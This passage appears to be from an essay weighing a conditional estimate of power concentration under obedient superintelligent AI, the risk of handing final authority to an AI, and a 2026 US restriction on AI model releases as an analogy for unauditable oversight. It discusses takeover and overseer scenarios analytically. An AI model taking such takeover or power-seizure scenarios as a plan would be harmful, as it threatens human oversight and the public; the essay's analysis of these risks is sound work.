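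The estimate rests entirely on judgement. The author combines overall gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates about smaller questions, and gives wide ranges. Breaking a question down can expose the reasoning, but small errors may multiply. If a route needs four things to happen in turn and each has a 50% chance, the route has a probability of about 6%. At 60% each, the probability is about 13%, and at 40% it is under 3%. Two careful people could easily differ that much over the chance of each step when the events have no precedent.

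The 23% figure is also conditional on both assumptions holding. For someone who thinks there is an even chance of that, it contributes only about 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability, plus the chance of the same outcome if either assumption fails. The remaining 77% includes rule by a party of several thousand, so it is not the chance of a free society.

The assumption that AIs obey their controllers undermines one of the oldest defences of an overseer. Yudkowsky had answered fears of a tribal chief by arguing that a designed mind need not share the human urge to abuse power. But a human chief directing an obedient superintelligence would still have that urge, and might restrict other minds out of jealousy or fear of losing office, even if the AI has no such motives.

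Handing final authority to an AI could remedy this, because the AI would take orders from no one. But somebody would first have to choose its values and decide when it was ready. The 25 people would have their best opportunity before the handover, and afterwards nobody could correct what they had done.

### A restriction that outsiders could not check

The United States government restricted access to AI models in 2026 for reasons that outsiders could not fully examine. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's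 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

It is hard to tell how voluntary the framework is, because a request carries more weight when the government making it can also force a withdrawal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

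The government may have had good reasons to withhold details of its tests, which could help people misuse the models or help developers train models to pass. But the refusal would look the same if the tests were poor or if officials used them to favour some companies. This problem of auditing withheld information arose here without any superintelligence. The restriction ended after 19 days, but that does not show whether it had been necessary.

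The comparison with a superintelligent overseer fails in several ways. Anthropic kept its computers, staff and models. It could hire lawyers, speak to journalists and lobby Congress, and voters can replace the administration. The government also needed the companies' cooperation and wanted early access to their models, because the companies understood those models better than officials did. A superintelligent overseer would understand a weaker mind better than that mind understood itself, and would not need its cooperation.

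Anthropic was therefore in a much better position than a weaker superintelligence living under an overseer would be. The two withdrawn models are a closer match for that superintelligence, because they could not sue the Commerce Department, and whether they kept running depended on Anthropic, which owned the hardware.
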